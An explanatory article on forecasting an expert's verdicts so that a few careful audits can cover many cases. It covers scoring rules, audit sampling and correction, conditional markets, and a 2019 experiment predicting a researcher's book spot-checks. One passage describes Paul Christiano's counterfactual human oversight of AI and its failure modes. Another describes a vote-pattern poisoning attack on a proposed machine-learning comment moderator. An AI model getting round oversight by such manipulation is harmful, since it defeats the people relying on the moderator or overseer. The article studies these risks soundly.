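# Forecasting What an Expert Will Conclude: Predicted Judgment as a Way to Scale Scarce Expertise

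## What does it mean to forecast what an expert will conclude?

Forecasting an expert's conclusions is a way to apply scarce judgment to more cases. Many people, traders or programs predict what a trusted evaluator would decide about each case in a large set. The evaluator then decides a few of the cases, which shows how good the predictions were. The idea draws on forecasting research, betting markets and AI safety work, and it appeals mostly to people who have far more papers, grants or decisions to assess than competent assessors.

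Ozzie Gooen, who was building software for collecting forecasts, gave a simple illustration in 2018. Samantha scores research papers for quality on a scale from 1 to 10. She is very good at it, her procedure is long and thorough, and many people trust her scores. But there are far more papers than she can score, so a group of other people predict her scores, each giving a probability for every possible score. They might have a month to work through 100 papers, after which Samantha scores ten chosen at random. After several rounds, outsiders know how well the group predicts her scores and can start to rely on its predictions for the papers she doesn't score.

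The judge is the person, panel or jury whose conclusion others predict, in this case Samantha. The verdict is the conclusion the judge reaches after deliberating, which here is Samantha's score. A forecaster is anyone or anything that predicts the verdict beforehand.

### Truth, opinion and considered opinion

Predicting what is true, predicting what an expert thinks, and predicting what the expert would think after more work are easy to confuse. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a repository of data and code from researchers at Oxford and the research organization Ought, opens with a blog's statement that the city council of San Juan has voted unanimously to impeach the mayor. Whether the vote took place is a question of fact. A fact-checker who has seen only the headline might put the chance at 30%, then lower it to perhaps 2% after an afternoon with the council's minutes and the local papers.

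Studying a question usually helps an expert, but it can also mislead them. Suppose a vote never took place, the minutes are missing, and two local papers have copied the same false story. After careful work, the fact-checker's confidence that the vote took place could rise from 30% to 90%. A forecaster who knows where the story came from should give a probability near zero that the vote took place, 30% for the fact-checker's present opinion, and 90% for the fact-checker's verdict.

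Predicted judgment forecasts the verdict an expert would reach after study. The hope is that study moves good judges toward the truth, which would make a forecast of Samantha's eventual conclusion worth more than her first impression. Because she judges only a sample, she can also study each item for longer. Gooen suggested that a reviewer who normally spends four hours on a paper might spend 40 on each paper sampled.

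### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast assigns an outcome a number between 0 and 1. These numbers should at least be calibrated. Ought tells its volunteers that the things they judge 90% likely should happen roughly 90% of the time. But if Samantha gives 7 or more to 30% of all papers, a forecaster who says "30%" for every paper is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help find the good ones. A useful score also has to reward telling papers apart, and it should give forecasters no reason to report a probability they don't believe.

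The Brier score does both. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of yes and y is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the score of an unskilled predictor. The main alternative, the logarithmic score, is −ln(p) when the answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) when it is no.

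To see why a forecaster should report their beliefs honestly, suppose they believe there is a 70% chance that Samantha will give a paper at least a 7. The table shows their expected penalty for each number they might state. It includes a third rule, the distance between p and y, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list alongside the other two.

| Stated probability | Plain distance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
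|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% (the true belief) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

The Brier entry for 90%, for instance, is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, a forecaster who believes q and states p expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from real uncertainty, and the forecaster can't reduce it. The second is the added penalty for stating something other than one's belief. If the penalty is instead the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by stating 100%.

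A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, writing in 1950, with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add that such rules encourage careful assessment as well as honesty. Proper rules differ in how they penalize errors. A forecaster who says 99% and turns out wrong receives a penalty of 4.6 under the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit, while the Brier penalty for one question never exceeds 1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Of the two best-known public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the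 Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

With a small change, the Brier score also works for Samantha's verdicts, which are scores from 1 to 10 rather than yes or no. We can treat each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question (will she give at most 3? at most 4?) and add up the Brier scores. The continuous ranked probability score does the same for quantities that can take any value, and it is also proper.

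A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for honestly reporting what they believe about whatever settles the question. When an expert's verdict settles it, they have reason to be honest about what the verdict will be, but no particular reason to be right about the world. For example, a forecaster who knows the San Juan story is false, but thinks there is a 90% chance the fact-checker will rate it true, gets the best expected score by answering 90%. This incentive is the source of the worry that forecasters will learn deference instead of accuracy.

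A prediction market draws out beliefs through trade. A contract pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract sells for 70 cents, people commonly read the price as a 70% chance. A trader who puts the chance at 80% expects to gain ten cents on each contract bought at that price, and the buying pushes the price up. Contracts can also pay in proportion to a number, such as ten cents for each point of Samantha's score.

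### How far apart the targets can lie

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tried to predict what each participant would answer after time to think, and said explicitly that the truth was not the target. The study collected about 25,000 probability judgments from more than 800 people. Some questions were rough numerical comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others asked whether a statement by a US politician or journalist was true. Participants gave a fast answer and then had two chances to revise it. For the political statements, they gave the fast answer within 30 seconds and the last one after several more minutes, when they could use a search engine.

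One benchmark predictor knew the correct answer to every question and assumed that everybody would give it with full confidence. Its mean squared error was 0.242 on the political statements and 0.216 on the numerical comparisons. Predicting that everybody would say 50% did much better, with errors of 0.137 and 0.138, because people hedge and are sometimes wrong. A second benchmark predictor also knew the facts, but predicted the typical answer that people give when a statement is true or when it is false. Its errors were 0.112 and 0.111, so knowing the truth does help to predict people's answers if one also knows how people respond to it.

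This probably overstates the gap for real experts. The participants were volunteers with a few minutes per question, and their slow answers beat their fast ones by less than the researchers had hoped. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset has serious limitations. A specialist with a week should get closer to the facts. But they also mention in a footnote that the "truth" about the political statements came from professional fact-checkers. For questions like these, what researchers use as the truth is often itself a slower expert judgment.

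### Why make a person the target

Forecasters scored against an expert's conclusions may learn to predict the expert's mistakes, so it is better to score them against the actual answer when it will be known in reasonable time. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long argued for wider use of betting markets, writes in *How To Fund Prestige Science* (2018) that subsidized prediction markets suit questions whose answers we have a decent chance of eventually knowing and agreeing on. His examples are whether axions make up most dark matter and whether the death penalty reduces crime.

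No instrument can measure the answer to a question like "Was this grant valuable?", and any evidence may arrive decades after the money is spent. Forecasters usually predict something countable instead, but it is often not a good measure of value. For example, the staff of the discussion forum LessWrong could forecast how many posts it will carry. In a conversation with Gooen about forecasting, the forum writer Vaniver objects that such a forecast has no clear connection to whether the forum is any good, and that the things people care about are "extremely hard to put numbers on". Gooen asks whether groups could evaluate such things later in some formal way. A formal evaluation would have a date and a result, so people could forecast the result.

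Forecasting what an expert will conclude is similar to ordinary forecasting, because somebody has to settle every forecasting question by some procedure, even if it is only looking up last year's GDP on Wikipedia. Gooen counted existing forecasting sites as a special case of his scheme where the judge's job is trivial. Replacing the lookup with 40 hours of Samantha's attention makes it possible to forecast many more questions, but the answers can be no better than her judgment.

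### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, came to this idea through the problem of supervising machines. In the mid-2010s he described a program, Arthur, that estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. His essay *Human in counterfactual loop*, on the website Arbital, describes how this could work in practice. Each time the system needs human feedback, it consults a person with a probability of perhaps 0.001%. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said if consulted, and acts on that. One person can then oversee many machines, and can spend hours on a decision that a machine has to make in seconds. Christiano allows for a group in place of the individual, even "a democracy-in-the-loop".

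He also proposes recording the circumstances of a decision, having someone deliberate about it at length, and testing whether the machine or a person deciding on the spot came closer to the result. On this view, a human's snap decision is a forecast of what that human would conclude with more time, and possibly a poor one if the decision was rushed or frightening. With a good enough predictor, Christiano argues, any failure of the system is either a failure of prediction or a failure that real human oversight would have shared. The summary of his research grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, lists both as problems to solve. A system could do harm by predicting the person wrongly, and the person has to be able to give meaningful oversight in domains too complex to reason about unaided.

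Christiano (2016) proposed using this idea to moderate online discussions in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*. A trusted moderator would rule on a limited number of comments, and a machine learning model would predict the moderator's rulings on the rest, using readers' votes as evidence. Readers of the proposal soon found a way to attack it. Someone could set up fake accounts that vote in a fixed pattern on comments the moderator is sure to hide, wait for the model to learn the pattern, and then use the same pattern to bury a comment they dislike.

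Hanson's version, from November 2018, has the longest horizon. He thinks academics award prestige on crude and political grounds, and that historians with plenty of time and hindsight would do better. *How To Fund Prestige Science* proposes giving every scientific paper a small chance of being selected for study in, say, 30 years. Historians would then rank each selected paper against its contemporaries, based on how important its topic was, how true and new its claims were, how solid its arguments were, and how much influence it had or could have had with more attention. Several groups might rank each paper independently, with the median as the official rank. Until then, traders would buy and sell assets that pay according to that rank if the historians do study the paper, and the prices would serve as the best current estimate of the prestige it deserves. A journal could accept the submissions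 with the highest expected rank.

Hanson would have others re-examine a share of the historians' rankings 30 years later, and so on without end. Markets would estimate how far those successors will agree with each historian working now, and those estimates would decide who gets to be a judge. The 30 years are only for illustration. In *More Academic Prestige Futures*, Hanson has the historians look back after a century or two, and *Reforming Academic Incentives* leaves the ranking to experts chosen a hundred years from now. The proposal depends on whether separate teams of historians would produce similar rankings, because if they wouldn't, the traders would be betting largely on noise. Hanson suggested testing this first by hiring teams to rank random scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago.

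Gooen had published the Samantha example a day before Hanson's post, apparently by coincidence. He called the general scheme "prediction-augmented evaluation". It takes any process that produces good evaluations slowly and adds forecasters to produce many more of them, sooner. He doubted that formal markets were the right way to do this, since nobody had managed to subsidize them well for even a few dozen useful questions and his scheme would need thousands. He preferred sites where people state probabilities and build a track record. He was also wary of relying on one Samantha, because individuals may well fail to deliver evaluations they promised years earlier. He wanted an organization, or perhaps a legal trust, to back the promise. He also thought it would be tricky to find a judge whom several organizations with serious disagreements would all trust.

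## How can a few expert verdicts cover hundreds of cases?

An organizer with 100 new papers for Samantha would run one round like this:

1. List all the papers and publish the procedure that Samantha will follow.
2. Collect forecasts of her score for every paper, then close the forecasting.
3. Draw ten papers at random.
4. Have Samantha study and score those ten.
5. Score and pay the forecasters on those ten.
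6. Use the forecasts for the other 90, corrected for whatever errors the ten verdicts reveal.

An audit is the judge's evaluation of a case that people forecast. The audit rate is the share of those cases that the judge evaluates, here 10%.

By Gooen's figures, Samantha saves no time, because ten 40-hour audits and 100 four-hour reviews both take 400 hours. Instead of 100 quick verdicts, she gets ten thorough ones and forecasts of what she would have concluded from auditing the other 90 cases. This is better if the forecasts are closer to her 40-hour verdicts than her own four-hour scores would have been. If the extra 36 hours rarely change her mind, she might as well do all 100 quick reviews herself.

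Forecasting also takes time. Five people who each spend an hour on each of 100 papers put in 500 hours. Abramowicz (2021), in *Random Selection for Scaling Standards*, discusses a legal version of the idea, using the example of a fund to compensate people who lose out from a climate law, with millions of claims too varied for fixed rules. Claimants sell their claims to companies, a tribunal carefully values perhaps 1,000 claims drawn at random, and the government pays only the owners of those. Companies will offer more for claims they expect the tribunal to value highly. Abramowicz considers a similar objection, that this only disguises the judging, since private buyers now do most of it. He accepts that the judging has moved, but thinks buyers can do it informally, while official hearings have a high minimum cost.

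He also gives a reason to make audits thorough. Details that buyers expect the judges to ignore won't affect what buyers will pay. If forecasters know that Samantha will recheck the statistics in every paper she audits, they have a reason to look for statistical errors in all 100 papers.

### Why forecasters should try on every case

Forecasters who don't know which papers an expert will judge can't limit their effort to those. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, proposes markets that predict a jury's valuations of open-source software. It compares these forecasters to a student who has to study every topic because any of them may be on the exam.

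Suppose an hour's work on a paper would raise a forecaster's expected payment by $20 if Samantha were certain to audit it. With a 10% audit rate, an hour on any paper in the set is worth $2 before the draw. The forecaster may still spend longer on papers where an hour teaches more, but has no reason to favor a paper because it seems likelier to be audited. If the draw leaks before forecasting closes, an hour is worth $20 on each of the ten chosen papers and nothing on the rest.

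The draw therefore has to come after the forecasts, and people have to trust it. Abramowicz thinks random numbers from a spreadsheet would be good enough, but he also mentions the 1970 US draft lottery, where later analysis suggested that a man's chances of being drafted depended on when in the year he was born.

Random audits don't weaken the incentive to be honest. If every paper has the same chance of an audit, the expected score is the usual one multiplied by that chance, so the same forecast is still best. But $2 may be too little to pay for an hour of anyone's work.

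### Paying for forecasts that may never count

The organizer can restore the incentive to work by dividing each payment by the audit rate. Let S be what a forecaster would earn on a paper if Samantha audited everything, and let q be the audit rate. The organizer pays S/q if the paper comes up and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is q × S/q = S, whatever the audit rate. The expected square of the payment is q × (S/q)² = S²/q, so the variance is S²(1/q − 1), which grows as audits become rarer. For S = $20:

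| Audit rate | Payment if audited | Expected payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| 50% | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| 10% | $200 | $20 | $60 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $20 | $199 |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $20 | $632 |

The extra risk matters most to specialists. Someone who forecasts all 100 papers will collect exactly ten payments, so much of the luck averages out, but a specialist who knows enough to forecast only five has a 58% chance that none of them is audited. If the audit rate is zero, there are no payments to multiply, and scoring requires a method that doesn't rely on the judge.

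Legal scholars have proposed the same multiplication for courts. Abramowicz describes a plan by David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell to try only half of unsettled lawsuits and double the damages in those. Abramowicz's own scheme allows much larger multipliers because claimants sell their claims to companies, which spread the risk by holding thousands of them. With a one-in-1,000 chance of selection, a claim worth $100,000 would pay $100 million if selected. The government could also insure companies against this risk. For this claim, the company would put up $99.9 million, which it would lose if the claim were selected. Otherwise, the government would pay it $100,000. Either way, the company ends up with $100,000, assuming it has correctly predicted the tribunal's award.

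Abramowicz prefers a fixed fund, which the claims selected for audit share in proportion to their valuations. With too few audits, this overpays small claims and underpays large ones. For example, if the tribunal draws only two claims and both happen to be small, they split the whole fund. Abramowicz simulated 1,000 claims with evenly spread values. With two audits, the smallest claim received on average about 6.5 times its proper share, and the largest about 0.7 times. With 100 audits, the figures were 1.01 and 0.99. He thinks the same number of audits would work for 10 million claims or 100 million, so the judge's workload needn't grow with the number of claims.

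The draw can also help pay for the judge. Hanson (*Could Gambling Save Science*, 1990) considers a betting market that holds only $10. Judging costs $5, but the rules allow at most 10% of the money to go to the judge. He proposes an "audit lottery" that stakes the $10 on a chance to win $50. If the stake wins, 10% of the $50 covers the judge's fee, and every bet is worth five times as much. If it loses, the bets are worthless and no judging is needed.

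### Correcting the forecasts that nobody checks

Audits give forecasters a reason to be careful, and they also show how far off the forecasts are as a group. Suppose the forecasts for all 100 papers average 6.2, and Samantha's ten verdicts come out 0.4 below the forecasts for those papers on average. The natural correction is to take 0.4 off, which gives 5.8. Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator:

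corrected mean = mean forecast for all cases + mean of (verdict − forecast) for the audited cases

The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the forecasts are. If the forecasters forecast every case two points too high, Samantha's verdicts on a random sample will be two points lower than their forecasts, and the correction will subtract those two points.

Good forecasts make it precise. The organizer knows every forecast, so the only uncertainty is in the average error. If the errors on the ten audited papers have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of the corrected mean is 1.0/√10, or about 0.32. If Samantha's verdicts themselves vary with a standard deviation of 2.0, the average of the ten verdicts alone has a standard error of 2.0/√10, or about 0.63. In a large set, it would take 40 audits to reach 0.32 without the forecasts. (For ten papers out of only 100, both standard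 errors are really about 5% smaller.)

Ten audits is still a small sample. The average error of −0.4 is only a little larger than its standard error of 0.32, so unbiased forecasters could quite easily produce it by chance.

Machine learning researchers now use the same idea with a trained model as the forecaster. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) combine a model's predictions for many cases with a few trusted measurements, and they acknowledge that their estimate of a mean is the difference estimator. They extend the correction to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, with confidence intervals that require no assumptions about the model's quality. For example, to estimate the share of papers that would get at least a 7, a researcher could take the share of all papers with forecasts of 7 or more, then add the share of audited papers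 with verdicts that high minus the share of audited papers with forecasts that high.

The 95% interval for a mean is the corrected estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(a/n + b/N), where a is the variance of the errors on the n audited cases and b is the variance of the forecasts on the N other cases. The second term matters if those N cases are a sample of something larger, such as all papers in the field. When N is large, this term is small, and the variance of the errors mostly determines the interval's width.

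Bad forecasts don't bias the estimate, but they can make it less precise than an estimate from the verdicts alone. Suppose the forecasts vary as much as Samantha's verdicts, with a standard deviation of 2.0, but are unrelated to them. The forecast errors then have a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, and the standard error with ten audits rises from 0.63 to 0.89. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that, in general, when the audit rate is low, forecasts help if their variance is less than twice their covariance with the verdicts.

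The usual remedy is to trust the forecasts only partly. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a formula equivalent to subtracting the average forecast for the audited cases from the average forecast for the unaudited ones, multiplying the difference by λ, and adding the result to the average audited verdict. If the draw happened to pick papers with low forecasts, this raises the estimate. The organizer uses the forecasts in full at λ = 1 and ignores them at λ = 0. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

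With the best λ and a large set of forecasts, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between forecasts and verdicts. A correlation of 0.87 halves the standard error, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by only 13%. The organizer also has to estimate the best λ from the audits, which is hard when there are few. Song and colleagues report that, for normally distributed data, the method beats using the verdicts alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of audits. That threshold is 0.35 for ten audits and 0.10 for 100.

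All of this depends on keeping the forecasts separate from the verdicts that check them. If the organizer uses the ten verdicts to give the best forecaster more weight, then measures the new combined forecast's error on the same ten papers, the forecast will look more accurate than it is. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping", and in their test on housing prices it produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. The organizer could instead choose the weights from earlier rounds, or split the audits into groups and use each group to check a forecast whose weights were chosen from the other groups.

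The correction applies to the average and may not improve any particular forecast. Suppose half the papers are theoretical and half experimental, and the forecasters are 1.3 points too high on the theoretical ones and 0.5 too low on the experimental ones. The average error is still −0.4. Taking 0.4 off every forecast improves the forecasts for the theoretical papers but leaves those for the experimental papers 0.9 too low. The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't help a committee that wants to fund the best five. The audits do give the committee a fair idea of how far off a typical forecast is.

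### Markets that pay only if the judge rules

The same arrangement works with traders, using contracts that settle only if the judge rules on the case. In the simplest version, the organizer cancels all trades on the papers Samantha doesn't audit and returns the money. But this has the same weakness as unscaled payments, because a trader who spots a wrong price profits from it only one time in ten.

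Yeung and colleagues deal with this by splitting each dollar into tokens, in a design meant for scores between 0 and 1. In Samantha's round, a trader would hand over $1 and receive 100 tokens, one for each paper. When Samantha audits ten papers, those papers' tokens become worth ten cents each and the other 90 become worthless, so the full set always pays $1. A token is worth about one cent before the draw, so the token for an audited paper rises about tenfold in value, the same multiplier as dividing payments by the audit rate.

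The trader can then split the token for one paper into an "up" token and a "down" token. If Samantha gives the paper 8 out of 10, the up token pays eight cents and the down token pays two. A trader who thinks the up token is underpriced keeps it and sells the down token. This lets a trader use one dollar to bet on all 100 papers at once.

The price of a paper's up token, relative to the price of its whole token, estimates the score Samantha will give the paper if she audits it. If papers are drawn for audit at random, this is also the best estimate of the score she would give the paper whether or not it is drawn, because traders learn nothing about the paper from the draw. If selection for audit is related to the paper's quality, the two estimates differ.

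For example, *How To Fund Prestige Science* suggests markets in the rank a paper will deserve if a particular journal publishes it. Suppose a submission has a 20% chance of acceptance, and traders expect a score of 8 if the editors accept it and 5 if they don't, because the editors may see merits that the traders have missed. The price conditional on acceptance would be 8, but the paper's expected score is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6. If an editor treats the 8 as a recommendation and accepts the paper without reviewing it, the acceptance is no longer evidence of merits the traders missed, so the expected score is still 5.6.

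*Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* proposes bets on scientific claims, to be settled only if academics have reached a strong consensus by some later date. The argument is that patrons' subsidies would then go to topics where people will find something out. However, the price reflects only how likely the claim is to be judged true if academics reach a consensus, so a claim could trade at 90% with very little chance of ever being settled.

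### Choosing cases instead of drawing them

A random draw will often assign Samantha papers that nobody disagrees about, and 40 hours on an obviously mediocre paper seems like a waste. Organizers will be tempted to assign her the disputed or top-ranked papers instead, or to let people pay for an audit when they think a forecast is wrong. In the *Deep Funding* design, the jury would examine projects with volatile prices, or ones where somebody has paid for an evaluation. Yeung and colleagues expect paid evaluations to be rare, and want them mainly to deter manipulation. Selecting cases this way is hard to reconcile with their argument for the conditional prices, which assumes that the jury's cases are random.

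If someone picks which cases to audit, the audits still settle those cases but can be a poor guide to the rest. Suppose all 100 papers deserve a 6, but the forecasters mistakenly predict 7 for half of them and 5 for the other half, so their average is correct. If Samantha audits ten of the papers with the highest forecasts, she gives each a 6, and the forecasters seem to be a full point too high. An organizer who then lowered every forecast by a point would change a correct average of 6 to 5.

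Real differences between papers make the effect smaller, but they don't remove it. Let each forecast f be the verdict plus an independent error that averages zero. A forecast can be high because the paper is good or because the error is positive, and it is usually a bit of both. If verdicts and errors are roughly normally distributed, the expected error given the forecast is

(f − m) × (variance of errors) / (variance of verdicts + variance of errors)

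where m is the average forecast. With standard deviations of 2.0 for the verdicts and 1.0 for the errors, the fraction is 1/5. If the average is 6, a forecast of 9 will be 0.6 too high on average, and Samantha will typically give such papers 8.4. Auditing the lowest forecasts would make the forecasters look too pessimistic.

A forecaster who knows how noisy their impressions are can avoid this. Under a proper scoring rule, they do best to forecast 8.4 in the first place, and then their highest forecasts are right on average. But the problem comes back if the organizer picks papers by the highest forecast anyone made. Abramowicz mentions the same problem in auctions, where the company that wins a claim may be the one that overestimated its value most. Economists call this the winner's curse.

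Disputed papers probably have larger errors than most, so audits of them make the forecasters look worse than they are. Paid challenges reveal errors only where somebody expects to gain more than the fee. If a jury costs $500 and a correction would bring a software project an extra $300, nobody has a reason to challenge the mistake.

Forecasters may also try to influence which forecasts get scored. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who will hire one of two developers, using conditional markets on whether each would finish a project on time. The prices are 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert agrees with B's price but believes A's should be 70%. If the expert honestly raises A's price to 70%, the manager hires B and cancels the trades on A, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A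 and the expert profits from having improved A's price. The false forecast about B is never scored because B isn't hired.

The solution is to give every option some chance of selection and divide the score by that chance. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy for forecasters who consider each forecast on its own and care only about its expected payment. They also prove that no scoring rule can guarantee this if any option has no chance of selection. The organizer's maximum possible payment grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. This solution is a heavy burden for the manager, who must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse. It is much less of a burden for an organizer of audits, because an unnecessary audit at worst makes Samantha spend 40 hours on an uninteresting paper.

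An organizer can therefore favor disputed papers, as long as every paper keeps a known chance of an audit. Suppose 20 of the 100 papers are disputed and Samantha audits six of those, along with four of the 80 others. The audit rates are 30% and 5%, so the organizer multiplies payments by 3.3 for the disputed papers and by 20 for the rest. The correction needs the same weights. Suppose the verdicts average 1.0 below the forecasts for the disputed papers and 0.25 below for the others. The plain average of the ten errors is −0.7, but the disputed papers are only a fifth of the set, so the right correction is 0.2 × (−1.0) + 0.8 × (−0.25) = −0.4. But four verdicts now represent 80 papers, so if Samantha scores one of those four papers two points too low, the corrected average falls by 0.4, twice as much as it would with an even draw.

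## Can a small crowd predict a careful researcher?

The most direct test of this arrangement took place in autumn 2019 on Foretold, a forecasting site that Gooen was building. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher who wrote "epistemic spot checks" for her blog, investigating a few claims from the early chapters of a book to decide how far to trust the rest. In *Epistemic Spot Check Scaling Experiment* (2019), she asked her readers for $1,000 to $2,000 to cover her time, because the organizers had prize money for the forecasters but none for the judge.

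Two pilot rounds, on books about the fall of Rome, drew roughly a tenth of the forecasting effort of the main round, and the combined forecasts predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts poorly. Vague wording was one problem. When a question asked whether the burden of disease in Roman cities was "very high", she answered with a range of 60% to 90%, partly because nobody had defined the difference between "high" and "very high". Another question nearly reversed the book's claim about Roman population growth because she had misread it.

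The main round used *The Unbound Prometheus*, David Landes's history of the Industrial Revolution. Van Nostrand picked ten claims and rated each from 1 to 10 for its importance to the book's thesis. One was that Britain had laws more favorable to industry than continental Europe did. Another became a question about the average French wage as a percentage of the British one. She spent three minutes on a first estimate for each claim. Forecasters then had a few weeks to predict what she would say after about 45 minutes of research. She then drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours judging them. She could see the forecasters' evidence but not their probabilities.

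### Verdicts that are themselves distributions

Van Nostrand's verdict on a claim was usually a probability distribution over how likely she would think the claim was after ten more hours of research. In one of the pilots, she considered whether a summary fairly represented the views of the historian Walter Goffart. She had read mostly abstracts and publishers' descriptions, so she estimated that after ten more hours she would be between 68% and 92% confident that it did.

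Unlike a single probability, a distribution shows how much she expects research to change her view. Suppose she puts two claims at 50%. The first is that a coin tossed in 1750 landed heads. Research won't help, so her distribution is a spike at 50%. The second is that a certain mill opened before 1750. She knows that the records survive and expects to end up nearly sure one way or the other, so her distribution has one peak near 0% and another near 100%. Both distributions average 50%, as they should, because if she expected research to raise her probability on average, she should raise it now. Foretold let users make distributions like the second one by combining several curves.

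The forecasters had to predict the whole curve. The organizers scored them with a version of the logarithmic score in which zero is perfect and more negative numbers are worse. A natural version for distributions divides the scale into ranges. If the verdict gives range i the probability vᵢ and the forecast gives it fᵢ, the score is the sum of vᵢ × log₂(fᵢ/vᵢ). Suppose Van Nostrand's verdict gives a 10% chance that her eventual confidence will be below 60%, a 60% chance that it will be between 60% and 80%, and a 30% chance that it will be higher:

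| Forecast | Below 60% | 60% to 80% | Above 80% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the verdict | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0 |
| Close to the verdict | 20% | 50% | 30% | −0.06 |
| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.29 |
| Confident and wrong | 96% | 2% | 2% | −3.79 |

### What the forecasters achieved

Van Nostrand's *Forecasting Epistemic Spot Checks* (December 2019) links to the organizers' two reports on the results. The main group was 19 people from a mailing list for forecasting experiments, whom the organizers had recruited on other forecasting sites and at events for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A simple average of their final forecasts had a mean log score of about −0.5. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, as did the average forecast of a second group, paid workers from the online platform Positly. For comparison,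 someone who gives 70% to a yes-or-no event that then happens scores about −0.5, and someone who gives it 5% or 6% scores about −4.

The organizers also asked whether the forecasts were worth their cost. They defined a benefit-cost ratio:

(forecasters' information gain ÷ judge's information gain) ÷ (forecasters' cost ÷ judge's cost)

The experimenters treated the average of Van Nostrand's final distribution as the right answer for each claim. They calculated how much better her final distribution and the forecasters' average each scored on that answer than her three-minute estimate had, weighting claims by importance. They estimated costs from a survey about the value of the participants' time. A forecast from the group of 19 cost 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand, and the benefit-cost ratio was 72% or 73% (the reports give both figures). The forecasters therefore supplied roughly 87%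 of the information gain (0.72 × 1.20 = 86%, and 0.73 × 1.20 = 88%). The paid workers' ratio was negative because their forecasts gave less probability to her final answers than her own first estimates had.

At these prices, forecasting saves the judge's time but not money. Having forecasters cover every claim and Van Nostrand audit a tenth of them would cost 120% + 10% = 130% of the cost of having her judge them all. Neither figure includes the hours the organizers spent running the experiment. Gooen answered that Van Nostrand's time was fairly cheap compared with that of other judges one might use. If a judge cost ten times as much and the same forecasters did equally well, their cost would fall to 12% of the judge's and the ratio would rise to about 7. But a judge might be expensive because of specialist knowledge that the forecasters lack, and then they probably wouldn't do equally well.

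The group may also have been larger than necessary, since most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If two forecasters cost 2/19 of the total, they would cost about 13% as much as asking Van Nostrand. If they supplied half of the 87%, the ratio would be about 3.4. This estimate is optimistic because the first person to forecast on most claims was one of the best in the experiment. Later forecasters could see the current average and may have stayed close to it, which would make their contributions look smaller.

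### Better information or wider distributions?

Van Nostrand's first estimates were easy to improve on. A score of −4 suggests that after three minutes she was often far too sure of what she would later think. In the table above, the confident forecaster could gain 3.5 points by switching to equal thirds, without learning anything about the claim. One explanation the organizers suggested for the value of the first two forecasts was that most of the benefit came from adding uncertainty, and that averaging two or three distributions was enough to get it. If one forecaster expects her to end up near 20% and another near 80%, the average of their distributions covers both.

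The 87% figure has the same weakness. A narrow distribution that misses the right answer gets a very poor score, so a wider one can look much more informative even if its center is no better. A simple check would be to widen all of Van Nostrand's first estimates by the same amount and see how much the gap shrinks.

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the organizers also averaged the paid workers' forecasts, and the averages still scored about −4. But the paid workers didn't use the combined curves, which make it easy to leave some probability far from one's main guess. The main group may have done better partly because they were more skilled with the software.

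One reader thought the organizers were judging themselves too harshly. They had asked forecasters to predict Van Nostrand's whole distribution, but the benefit-cost ratio only measured how much probability forecasters put near its average. A forecaster who matched her uncertainty exactly could score worse than one who put all the probability near the average. Gooen agreed that the distinction had been confusing, but still thought it made sense, when measuring cost-effectiveness, to treat her distribution as an estimate of the right answer and ask who came closer.

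### How far to trust the comparison

The organizers called the project an exploration and warned that no single result was very robust. Only eight claims had verdicts. They added the paid workers after the main round had ended, and didn't tell them that Van Nostrand had written and would judge the claims. The paid workers earned about $15 an hour, with $35 bonuses for the top three, while the main group earned a base sum plus an amount that depended on how far they beat the average forecast. The main group also put in more effort.

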